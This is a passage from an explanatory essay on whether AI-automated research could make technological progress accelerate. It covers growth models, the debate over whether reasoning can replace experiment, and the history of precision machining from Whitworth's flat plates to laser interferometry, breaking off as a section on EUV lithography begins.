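Jaffe and Sherburn also add their trend to a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out this kind of judgment. If AI directs all research, software progress then sustains its own acceleration across most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains its acceleration only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations because they depend on a trend from one-chip tasks holding for research on thousands of chips.

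### Returns to hardware research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

Forethought seems to draw the opposite lesson from history. It estimates that each doubling of the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar, which makes hardware research look extremely productive.

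The two findings are compatible. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, a doubling every two years gives about 21 doublings of transistor numbers, or about five for each doubling of researchers. Bloom and his co-authors emphasize that steady exponential progress needed an ever larger research effort, while Forethought emphasizes that the effort grew far more slowly than the results. Transistor numbers and computing per dollar are different measures, but they have improved at broadly similar rates.

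The second view is more useful for a feedback loop. If doubling the research input more than doubles the output, the next doubling can come sooner. Five is far above that threshold, so Forethought gives about 65% odds that the chip technology loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

The five doublings came from increasing all inputs together. Bloom and his co-authors measured research input by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so a test wafer or an electron microscope counts as a certain number of "researchers". But AI would increase only the cognitive part of this input. Forethought acknowledges that this lowers the figure but thinks it probably stays above one.

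That again depends on the elasticity. If labour has a 70% share, doubling labour alone would yield roughly 3.5 doublings of computing per dollar at today's mix. This figure would stay the same however much labour AI supplied if the elasticity were 1, but with an elasticity of 0.5 it would fall to about 0.95, already below the threshold, once labour had grown tenfold with no extra equipment.

The difference in speed is just as large. At the historical rate, five doublings of computing per dollar take about ten years. Suppose AI suddenly provides 1,000 times as much cognitive labour, physical inputs stay fixed, and the historical relationship between cumulative research and results continues. The next five doublings then take about four and a half years with an elasticity of 0.5, or about six weeks with an elasticity of 1. The six-week figure is not credible, because the formula has no minimum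 time per cycle.

### Networks and weak links

Software and hardware research also help each other, so studying each loop separately can mislead. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) have developed a general model of such networks, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. The model tracks several stocks, such as algorithms, data and chips. For every pair, a table (a matrix) records how much faster one stock accumulates when the other is 1% larger. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

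As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1% more software makes software accumulate 0.7% faster, and the same is true of hardware. Neither can sustain acceleration alone, because additions to each stock grow more slowly than the stock itself. Now suppose that 1% more of either one also makes the other accumulate 0.4% faster. If both stocks grow by 1%, the additions to each grow by 1.1%, so the two together can sustain acceleration. The largest eigenvalue in this case is 1.1.

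This only works if software and hardware each benefit from the other. If fabs are already at full capacity and better software doesn't increase chip output, one of the two links is zero, and the largest eigenvalue falls back to 0.7 however much software benefits from hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues assume a strong link in their version, with 1% more economic output leading to 1% more investment in chips and 1% faster accumulation of chips. This is a reasonable simplification over the long run, but during a shortage, such as the current one in memory, some of the extra money may just raise prices. The condition also leaves out delays, so it can show that growth will accelerate but not how soon.

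*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy as a large set of necessary tasks, rather than two or three inputs, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Each task is a "weak link", so the scarcest one limits total output even when the output of every other task is unlimited.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Machines improved enormously over that period, but using better machines for the same tasks would have achieved little while people still did the rest by hand. The estimate depends on knowing which tasks became automated in which year. They got this information by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they admit is a "heroic" way to measure it.

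In simulations of the model, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates this with an example from research. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only after the vast majority of such links are gone.

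The weak-link logic of Jones and Tonetti's model applies to chipmaking, but the model's timeline does not. In the model, people do the scarce tasks, and automation removes the scarcity by giving those tasks to machines that improve quickly. Machines already do much of the work in a fab. When a wafer has to spend hours in a furnace, replacing workers doesn't shorten that step, so someone has to find a different process.

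Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a similar task model to AI research. He separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, leaving less computing for each. A software explosion therefore requires both to improve quickly enough.

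Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research input yields about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45. Both estimates are very uncertain, so he repeats the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both figures exceed their thresholds in 49% of the draws, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier limit, as it is in 80% of the draws.

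In this model, computing power only runs AI researchers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training new models. This omission makes little difference if experiments are as easy to replace as Whitfill and Wu's baseline suggests. But if their frontier estimate is right and the stock of chips is fixed, none of the 200,000 draws would produce an explosion unless AI also kept learning more from each experiment.

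## Arguments over whether reasoning can replace experiment

Thought can easily replace physical inputs in some kinds of research and hardly at all in others, and the elasticity of substitution doesn't explain the difference. Writers on AI have argued about why it exists since at least 2008, mostly with examples from physics and biology.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the case for experiment in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his website, The Technium. He attacked a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold, orders some from laboratories by email, and two days later has a device that can build advanced nanotechnology. "Thinkism" is his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems.

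Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary facts. Experiments would supply them, but the results take days, months or years because they depend on the speed of a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell could run faster, but Kelly argues that researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells, and those tests would be as slow as the cells themselves.

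If these premises are right, they rule out the two-day scenario. But they don't support Kelly's advice that readers can "relax", because he also hopes AI will speed up discovery significantly and doesn't estimate how many experiments it would need. When Kelly reposted the essay on Substack, a reader objected that scientists already experiment on detailed computer models of the physical world, and that this is a form of thinking, but conceded that a model won't cover everything.

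### How much one observation can teach

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the other direction with a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The bits form a picture, and ten years later a second one arrives. Physicists use the long gaps to work out what sort of universe the pictures come from, and by the fifth picture their theory predicts almost exactly what they see. The senders think far more slowly than the physicists and never suspect how much they have learned.

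Yudkowsky argues that people learn only a tiny fraction of what their observations could teach them. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that one bit of data can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But twenty bits could still be enough to pick one theory out of a million equally likely ones, and a single uncompressed frame from a basic webcam contains over seven million bits.

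A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits are useless for this purpose. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains plenty of data but almost no information. Video of a falling apple shows constant downward acceleration, but an accelerating spaceship or a floor that pulls on everything above it would produce the same video. To infer that masses attract each other, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view.

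Yudkowsky and titotal agree that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with. They are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that the AI would think of general relativity, while titotal denies that it would have good reason to believe the theory. An ideal reasoner may well list the right theory early on, but to rule out the others it needs an observation for which the theories make different predictions.

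Yudkowsky has been cautious about evidence for his claim. In 2009, commenters on the LessWrong post *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* discussed a program that had found conservation laws in experimental data. Yudkowsky agreed with a critic that the program didn't support his claim, because its designers had told it what kind of law to look for.

He has more recently conceded more to Kelly. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, has a page called *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The page accepts that very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but says they could wait less by finding the answer in old data, inventing a quicker test, running many unreliable tests in parallel, or building a device that works whichever theory is true.

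They could also combine tests and work out the individual results afterwards. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. Testing them separately could take 999 tests. But a chemist could number the samples in binary and make one mixture for each of the ten digits, containing every sample with a 1 in that position. The mixtures that test positive show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1, so ten tests are enough to identify it. All ten can run at once, so the search takes one round. This works only because the chemist knows that exactly one sample is contaminated and that mixing won't hide the contamination.

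Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as a real example. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept improving their methods. Most of the mapping happened in the final two years, which is more telling than the modest savings on a fifteen-year plan.

### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects both extremes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

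Amodei lists five things that could limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of complex systems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. He says experiments in hardware and materials science, like those on cells and animals, take a certain amount of time. Many experiments must also happen in sequence, so a major project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

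He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

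The tenfold figure rests on a judgment about where discoveries come from. Amodei notes that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy searching. This is some evidence, but successful researchers also get better equipment and more staff, so their record can't be credited to intelligence alone. His point that many discoveries could have come years earlier is stronger. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

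In an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Amodei said a discovery like CRISPR was one of the few things he was slightly less sure AI would manage, because such work is hard to verify. He was still about 90% confident that there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

### Theories and constants

How far reasoning can replace an experiment depends on what the experiment is for. Researchers may use one to choose between known theories, measure an unknown constant, discover an effect nobody suspected, or show that a particular object works.

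Reasoning can help most in choosing between theories, because the evidence needed may already exist. Mercury's orbit had puzzled astronomers for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could therefore have accepted the theory before the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight. They say this test took eight years to arrive, though it came less than four years after Einstein finished the theory. His 1911 version had predicted half as much bending, and he corrected it by further reasoning before anyone had successfully measured the bending. This correction arguably supports their argument better than Mercury's orbit does.

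The Mercury example also depended on centuries of telescope observations. If existing data don't distinguish between theories, better reasoning can't choose between them. Kelly and Amodei both give the example of particle physics, which has plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from accelerators. A smarter physicist might design a cheaper accelerator or build one sooner, but getting the data would still require building it.

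Engineers can sometimes design for both of two competing theories instead of choosing between them. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, GPS satellites had one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This works well for two theories but becomes expensive if a design has to allow for dozens of unknowns at once.

Measuring a constant is harder to avoid. A number with six significant digits contains only about twenty bits of information, but every bit has to be correct. titotal's example is the strength of gravity. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that, in a vacuum, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s with heavy lead balls and a delicate hanging balance, which he enclosed to keep out moving air.

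Physicists can calculate a material's properties without making a sample if they know the equations that govern it and can solve them accurately enough. Otherwise they have to measure those properties, which is slow because reducing random error tenfold takes a hundred times as many measurements with the same instrument. A better instrument can reduce the error without the extra measurements, so an AI may achieve more by improving the instrument than by analysing its output.

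### Effects nobody suspected

A simulation includes only the effects that its programmers put in or that follow from the equations they chose. It can reveal surprising consequences of known laws, but it can't reveal a law missing from those equations, however long it runs. The history of CRISPR shows the roles of both observation and reasoning. Biologists found the strange repeated sequences by accident while studying a bacterium's DNA, but the later idea of using the system for gene editing depended much more on thought.

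*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), by the British research funding agency ARIA, tests how well AI can find unfamiliar laws when it is free to experiment. The researchers built five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had about five hidden rules that contradicted how things work on Earth. An AI system had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to propose theories, test them and submit an answer.

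Scores rose sharply over the six months to June 2026. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, genetics or physics worlds, and some rules were not found by any model ARIA tested. The scoring was generous, since it counted the best of three attempts and didn't penalise wrong rules. Both models are now outdated, so the rapid improvement matters more than the scores themselves.

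The results count against the view that AI can only recombine laws it has already read about. They don't show that AI can do without experiments, because the systems had to use the instruments to learn anything about these worlds. Simulated instruments also respond almost immediately, and the systems couldn't have completed even one reading in 24 hours if each had taken a week.

### Showing that an object works

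A correct theory doesn't guarantee that a particular object will work, because the object may differ from its design. Suppose engineers test a component n times, independently, and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

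If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After a hundred clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, however capable the experimenter is. If one trial fails, about 4.7 million trials are needed.

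This is a minimum number of trials, which may not take long to complete. A thousand machines can finish in 50 minutes if each trial lasts a second, but if each lasts a month, the work takes at least a month however many machines are used. Chips are easier to test in large numbers, because testing one large AI chip tests tens of billions of transistors. However, transistors on the same chip share a manufacturing history, so they aren't independent trials, and engineers have to sample many wafers.

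Prior knowledge can reduce the number. General intelligence is no substitute for it, and someone who considers every failure rate equally likely at the start still needs about three million trials. Several kinds of knowledge do help:

- **Earlier versions.** If engineers know that a new component is similar enough to an old one for its record to count as two million clean trials, they need only one million more.
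- **Safety margins.** Measuring how much load each part can bear gives more information than recording whether it broke. If strength follows a normal distribution, and the average of 300 parts is at least 5.1 standard deviations above the load, that is enough to show a failure rate below one in a million.
- **Independent backups.** If a device fails only when two independent parts both fail, each part needs a failure rate of only one in a thousand. About 3,000 clean trials of each are enough.
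- **Causes of wear.** Engineers who know how heat speeds up ageing can test parts at high temperature, as chipmakers do, and learn in weeks what would otherwise take years.

The reduction is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. In the example with 300 parts, suppose one part in 100,000 has a hidden crack and fails under load. The sample has a 99.7% chance of containing no cracked parts, so the calculation would probably approve a component that fails at least ten times too often. A better reasoner might think of cracks and suggest a way to scan for them, but it would have to examine real parts to learn how common they are.

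Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and small effects take many patients to detect. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter, so more effective drugs would get through trials faster. But a stronger effect doesn't make rare side effects easier to detect. If 20,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate of that reaction could still be about 1 in 6,700.

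AI research needs less certainty than medicine. A data centre can replace a chip that fails, and an experimental chip can be useful even if many copies are faulty. The figure of three million trials therefore applies to parts that must almost never fail, and not every cycle of hardware improvement needs that many.

### Protein structure as a test case

Both sides of the argument used protein folding as an example long before AI could predict it well. In the scenario Kelly rejected, an AI solves the problem in hours, and in Yudkowsky's fiction, humans solve an alien version of it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can often predict the shape from the sequence about as accurately as a laboratory can measure it. By 2022, DeepMind had published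 predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold did much better than decades of careful physics modelling, which Amodei calls a proof of principle, though with a narrow tool in a narrow field. It replaced a great deal of laboratory work without requiring a superhuman AI. This supports Yudkowsky's view that existing data can contain far more than people have extracted from it.

But AlphaFold learned from experimental data, roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and placed in a public archive over about fifty years. It also compares the sequences of related proteins, because two positions that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in the folded shape. Biologists had to collect those sequences too. The physics models were closer to what Kelly meant by thinkism, since they tried to derive the shape from known laws, and they were much less successful.

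However, the example weakens Kelly's argument about simulations, because checking a model on a sample can justify using it on many similar cases. In 2020, the organisers of a regular blind test gave AlphaFold the sequences of about a hundred proteins whose shapes laboratories had recently measured but not published. The measurements took time, as Kelly would expect, but researchers didn't have to repeat them for each of the 200 million later predictions.

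AI prediction of protein shapes is less reliable for proteins unlike those in the sample, and a correct shape doesn't show that a protein will work as a medicine. Researchers who design new proteins with AI still make the promising ones and test them.

The nearest equivalent in chipmaking would be a model that predicts what a manufacturing recipe does to a wafer. Chipmakers have plenty of measurements from the processes they already run, but they keep most of them secret. A new kind of transistor or a new material would have few measurements at first, so someone would have to make and measure enough samples to train the model.

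## The history of precision before the microchip

Engineers have used machine tools to make better machine tools for about 250 years, which is probably the oldest case of recursive improvement in physical equipment. A lathe cuts screws for other lathes, and measuring instruments help engineers make the parts for better instruments. Accuracy can improve this way only if a tool can make something more accurate than itself. Otherwise every new machine would have the errors of the machine that made it, plus some of its own.

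### Flat surfaces without a flat reference

Engineers need flat surfaces to guide the moving parts of a machine and to measure from. A workshop with an accurate flat plate can use it to check others. A worker coats the accurate plate with a thin layer of pigment and rubs the new plate against it. The pigment marks the new plate's high spots, and the worker scrapes them down and repeats the test. The first accurate plate is harder to make because there is no accurate plate to check it against.

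Fitting two plates to each other doesn't ensure that they're flat, because a domed plate can fit a hollow one. Joseph Whitworth, an English toolmaker, solved this problem in the 1830s by adding a third plate. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* quotes his account, which amounts to the following steps. The numbers are only examples, in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

1. Suppose plate A is hollow by 10 micrometres at its centre. The worker scrapes plate B until it fits A, which leaves B domed by 10.
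2. The worker scrapes plate C until it also fits A, so C is domed by 10 as well.
3. The worker puts B and C together. Two domes touch only in the middle, and the gap at the edges is 20 micrometres, twice the error of either plate. The worker scrapes both centres until the plates fit.
4. If the worker removed the same amount from each, B and C are now flat. More likely, one is still domed by perhaps 2 micrometres and the other is hollow by 2. The worker fits A to one of them and starts another round.

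In this example the error shrinks fivefold in one round. The process can continue until the remaining errors are too small for the colour to reveal.

The algebra is short. Let a, b and c be the heights of the domes on the three plates, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when their heights add up to zero, so if every pair fits,

a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0.

The first two equations make a equal to c. The third then becomes 2a = 0, so all three plates are flat.

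This method deals with domes and hollows but not with twisted plates. In *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, Jim Ash describes three square plates, each with two opposite corners slightly high and the other two slightly low, like a saddle. Turning one plate face down onto another swaps its left and right, as closing a book does, so every high corner lands on a low one. Three identical saddles therefore fit together in every pairing. To reveal the twist, the worker turns one plate of each pair by 90 degrees, which brings the high corners together.

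A plate whose rim has four high points and four low points, evenly spaced, still fits after a 90-degree turn, although Ash looked for another shape that would and thought none existed. The mismatch appears when the plate is turned 45 degrees. Rims with more waves need smaller turns to reveal the error. Trying many angles catches all of them, because a plate that fits at every angle must have the same height all round any circle about its centre. The three equations then apply at each distance from the centre, and only a flat surface satisfies them. Wayne Moore's book *Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy* (1970) is a classic on the subject, and CircuitousRoot, a website about old machinery, recommends it to anyone who thinks comparing three plates is enough by itself.

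The accuracy of the three plates comes from comparing them with one another and correcting them, so none has to be accurate at the start and no better plate is needed as a reference. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, described making plates in threes as the only way to originate a true plane.

Whitworth probably learned the method from Henry Maudslay, a London engineer he had worked for, whose workers also made plates in threes. Whitworth improved it by scraping the plates to finish them, instead of grinding them. Scraping removes metal only where the colour shows a high spot. The Linda Hall Library says Maudslay's surfaces were flat to a thousandth of an inch (25 micrometres) and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter (0.25 micrometres). The second figure seems plausible only for small plates, since a good modern plate 25 centimetres square may still be out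 by 3.5 micrometres.

### From steam engines to gauge blocks

The tools that led to modern machining began with steam engines. Wonders of World Engineering quotes a letter in which James Watt was delighted with an 18-inch engine cylinder whose widest and narrowest diameters differed by only three-eighths of an inch, almost a centimetre. Steam leaked through gaps like that. John Wilkinson, an ironmaster, solved the problem in about 1775 with a boring mill designed for cylinders. In older mills, the cutter sat on the end of a long bar and tended to follow the crooked hole in the casting. Wilkinson ran a stiff bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends, which kept the cutter on a straight line. Watt's business partner reported that a 50-inch cylinder was out by no more than the thickness of an old shilling, a millimetre or so. Watt had thought of his improved engine in 1765, and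 the first ones went to work for customers in 1776.

Jesse Ramsden's dividing engine, which marked the degrees on navigational instruments, was accurate for a different reason. It had a large wheel with 2,160 teeth, and one turn of a screw moved the wheel by one tooth, or a sixth of a degree. Ramsden cut the teeth by running a toothed screw around the wheel hundreds of times, which evened out the differences between them. He could also check the result without an outside standard, because the angles around a circle always add up to 360 degrees. He finished a much better engine in the mid-1770s, seven or eight years after his first. Marking out a sextant by hand was slow, skilled work, but the engine did it in less than an hour.

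Maudslay built his screw-cutting lathe around 1800. In such a lathe, a "lead screw" moves the cutting tool along while the workpiece turns, so the new screw copies the lead screw, including its errors. But the nut on the lead screw grips many threads at once, which averages out their individual faults. A toolmaker can also measure the remaining error, correct it, and use the better screw in the next lathe. With a good screw, Maudslay made a bench micrometer that could show differences of a thousandth of an inch. He called it the "Lord Chancellor" because its measurements were treated as final.

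Whitworth's measuring machine of 1840 combined a fine screw with true flat surfaces. He showed it at the Great Exhibition in 1851. Its theoretical resolution was a millionth of an inch, or 25 nanometres, but its true accuracy was certainly worse, because an inch of steel grows by that much when it warms by less than a tenth of a degree. The machine let workshops make parts to a gauge instead of filing each one to fit the part next to it. Whitworth had gone to work for Maudslay in 1825, so the step from Maudslay's workshop to this machine took about fifteen years.

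Length is harder to establish than flatness or angle, because comparing bars with each other never shows how long a metre is, so a toolmaker has to start from a standard. But the toolmaker can divide that standard without losing accuracy. If two equal blocks together match a 100-millimetre bar that is one micrometre too long, each block is only half a micrometre too long, apart from any error in the comparison. In 1896 the Swedish toolmaker Carl Edvard Johansson designed a set of about a hundred steel blocks that cling together when a worker slides one onto another. A workshop could combine a few blocks to make any of about 20,000 lengths. Distant factories could then make parts that fitted each other, and over the next two decades the blocks became the usual way to bring accurate lengths into a factory.

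The feedback continued in the twentieth century. In 1932 Moore Special Tool, a small Connecticut firm that later published Wayne Moore's book, needed to make dies for local clock and brass makers. No machine on the market was accurate enough, so the firm built its own, with a hardened and polished lead screw instead of the usual soft one. Other companies wanted the machine too, and the American Precision Museum's *Richard P. Moore* credits the design's inventor with giving metalworking plants an extra decimal place of accuracy.

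### Measuring with light

Gauge blocks can only be as accurate as the measurements used to check them. *Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST* (Swyt, 2001), by a long-serving physicist at the institute, gives the figures. Before 1917 the institute used mechanical contact and microscopes to compare blocks with rulers, and it compared the rulers with a platinum-iridium metre bar, with an uncertainty of about 0.75 micrometres. In 1922 it began to use interferometry, which compares a light beam reflected from the top of a block with one reflected from the surface it stands on. The combined beams form bright and dark bands, which shift by one full band whenever the height changes by half a wavelength, roughly 0.3 micrometres. By estimating fractions of a band, the institute cut the uncertainty to about 0.075 micrometres.

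According to the 1912 Royal Society paper, an interferometer's accuracy depends on the flat surfaces along which its parts slide. Workers made those surfaces by scraping, so scraped plates helped to make an instrument that could measure plates and blocks better than colour could.

The laser, invented in 1960, made interferometry practical over much longer distances, because its light stays regular enough to form clear interference bands over many metres. NIST began using a new interferometer for measuring rulers in 1965. In the following decades, laser interferometers also guided diamond-turning machines, which cut metal mirrors to within a few hundredths of a micrometre. In 1983 the metre was redefined as the distance light travels in a set fraction of a second.

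At this stage, the definition of the metre improved far more than the measurement of objects. According to Swyt, the uncertainty in reproducing the metre fell from about two parts in a million with the platinum bar to 2.5 parts in a hundred billion with the laser, an 80,000-fold improvement. Yet from 1960 to 2000, the uncertainty in measuring a one-metre ruler fell only threefold, from 0.25 to 0.08 micrometres. Temperature had become a bigger problem than the light. A metre of steel grows by about 12 micrometres for each degree it warms, so a laboratory has to hold it within a thousandth of a degree to keep its length steady to 12 nanometres.

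Software made it possible to correct some errors without making better parts. If a machine always moves two micrometres too far at a certain position, a computer can subtract two micrometres there. NIST developed this technique for measuring machines in 1977. *Three Dimensional Metrology* explains that the institute chose a Moore machine for this work because the machine returned to the same position within about 25 nanometres. Software can't correct random errors this way, so a machine's repeatability limits how much software can improve it. A less accurate machine would have had more room for improvement, but too much of its error would have been random.

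### Taniguchi's chart

In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi published a chart of the best machining accuracy reached at each date in the twentieth century, with separate curves for different kinds of machining. He extended the curves into the future. *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision* (Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa, 2019) describes the chart as the Moore's law of machining.

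Swyt summarises the trend as a tenfold improvement every twenty years, which means the error halves about every six years (20/3.32, since ten is about 2^3.32). His earlier report, *Challenges to NIST in Dimensional Metrology* (1992), describes the trend as a threefold improvement every ten years, or a halving every 6.3 years.

Six years is probably too fast as an average for the whole century. For ordinary machine tools, Swyt's own figures run from about 10 micrometres in 1920–1940 to less than 1 micrometre from 1980 onwards. That is roughly tenfold in at least forty years, which would mean a halving time of twelve years or more. Later values on the chart also imply a slower pace:

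| Kind of machining | Chart, 1980 | Chart, 2000 | Chart, 2020 | Halving time, 1980–2020 | Limit in a 2021 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine tools | 7.5 µm | 1 µm | 0.2 µm | About 8 years | 0.8 µm |
| Precision (such as diamond turning) | 75 nm | 10 nm | 5 nm | About 10 years | 8 nm |
| Ultraprecision (such as ion beams) | 5 nm | Below 1 nm | 0.3 nm | About 10 years | 0.8 nm |

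The 1980 and 2000 values are from Swyt's 1992 report and the 2020 values are from Zhang and colleagues, so small discrepancies may come from differences in how the curves were read. The last column is from *Estimation of Minimum Uncut Chip Thickness during Precision and Micro-Machining Processes* (2021). Its figures mark the boundaries between the three classes and aren't records. If they are close to the best each class can do, the halving time since 1980 has been 13 to 16 years.

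Zhang and colleagues judge the predictions very close to the practice of 2019, especially for ultraprecision work. Their own figures for diamond turning fit less well. They give an accuracy of better than 100 nanometres for the overall shape of a part, and only the smoothness of its surface reaches about a nanometre. The trend therefore depends a good deal on how accuracy is defined.

The curves also combine very different techniques. Lathes account for only part of the improvement from micrometres to nanometres, and the ultraprecision curve includes the printing of computer chips. Precision can't keep improving at this rate for much longer, since atoms are 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres across and the mirrors for EUV lithography already need an accuracy of about 0.1 nanometres.

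### What set the pace

One explanation for the slow pace is that measurement has to improve along with manufacturing, because a factory can't keep parts within a tolerance it can't measure. *Metrological Issues in Precision-Tolerance Manufacturing* (Swyt, 1993) gives the usual rules of thumb, which are that inspection should be four to ten times as accurate as the tolerance, and the national standard four to ten times as accurate as the inspection. Making parts ten times as accurate therefore requires inspection and the national standard to become ten times as accurate too.

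Heat, wear and handwork slow each of these improvements. New castings contain stresses that gradually bend them, so toolmakers used to wait months before finishing them. The American toolmaker Brown & Sharpe planed the steel bars for a new length standard in 1893, then left them for several months. Scraping is also slow. Okuma's *Hand Scraping Sets the Foundation for CNC Machining Accuracy and Long-Term Stability* describes workers who still scrape parts of computer-controlled machine tools by hand to align them within millionths of an inch.

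But delays of months don't explain a halving time of six years or more. At a six-year halving time, the error shrinks by about 11% a year, so even if each generation of tools took a full year to cast, season, scrape and test, it would need to be only slightly better than the last to keep up with the trend. Some single steps brought much larger gains. For example, the change to interferometry improved the measurement of gauge blocks tenfold. The next tenfold improvement took almost eighty years, until 2000. A fixed physical delay in each generation wouldn't produce such an uneven record, although the easier gains may have come first.

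The other explanation is that a lack of customers, money and trained people held back progress. Some ideas were available long before anyone used them in a workshop. The astronomer William Gascoigne used a fine screw to measure small distances in a telescope around 1640, but Maudslay's bench micrometer came more than 160 years later. An obituary of Whitworth in the journal *Engineering* said that others had already suggested all of his notable inventions, including the true plane and the measuring machine. According to the same obituary, he chose his career because steam power was creating a huge demand for machinery and there were too few tools to make it.

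Skill also spread slowly, mostly through people who moved from one workshop to another. Whitworth spent eight years in London, working for Maudslay and other leading toolmakers, before he opened his own business in Manchester. The British government recognised the problem early and paid Ramsden for his dividing engine on condition that he publish the design and teach other instrument makers to build it.

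Demand explains the timing of several later improvements. Around 1917 manufacturers began to want parts accurate to 2.5 micrometres, and NIST worked out that it would have to measure gauge blocks to a hundredth of that, or 0.025 micrometres. Its first interferometers came within a factor of three of this target by 1922, and it reached the target in 1935. In the 1980s, by contrast, its accuracy for larger parts stayed at about one micrometre for a decade while industry came to need half a micrometre. Swyt reports that NIST used the same measuring machine throughout. The construction-equipment maker Caterpillar complained that for three years it couldn't get certain length standards certified at NIST and had to send them to Germany. Since a German laboratory could already do the work, the laws of physics did not cause this delay.

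On balance, the second explanation accounts better for the decades between steps, and the first for the months within each step. But the two are hard to separate fully. Gascoigne's idea may have taken so long to reach workshops partly because nobody could cut screws well enough for a workshop instrument, and customers didn't ask for better cylinders until Watt had an engine that needed them. The surviving history also includes few of the failed screws and warped plates, so it doesn't show how many physical trials each step took.

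If missing knowledge caused most of the delay, AI could speed up this kind of progress considerably. It could find neglected ideas, teach methods to any workshop, and design corrections for a machine's repeatable errors. It would help less with skills that people learn by touch, unless robots learned them too. Some physical delays were also avoidable. Engineers found that heating a casting to several hundred degrees relieves much of its stress within hours, and many of them no longer leave castings to age for months.

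## The development of extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest layers of today's leading AI chips. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher in Japan, presented the first EUV images in 1986, but the first products containing EUV-printed chips did not go on sale until 2019. Many of the people involved have described those 33 years, including the failures, so it is much easier to see what took time in developing EUV than in making Whitworth's plates.

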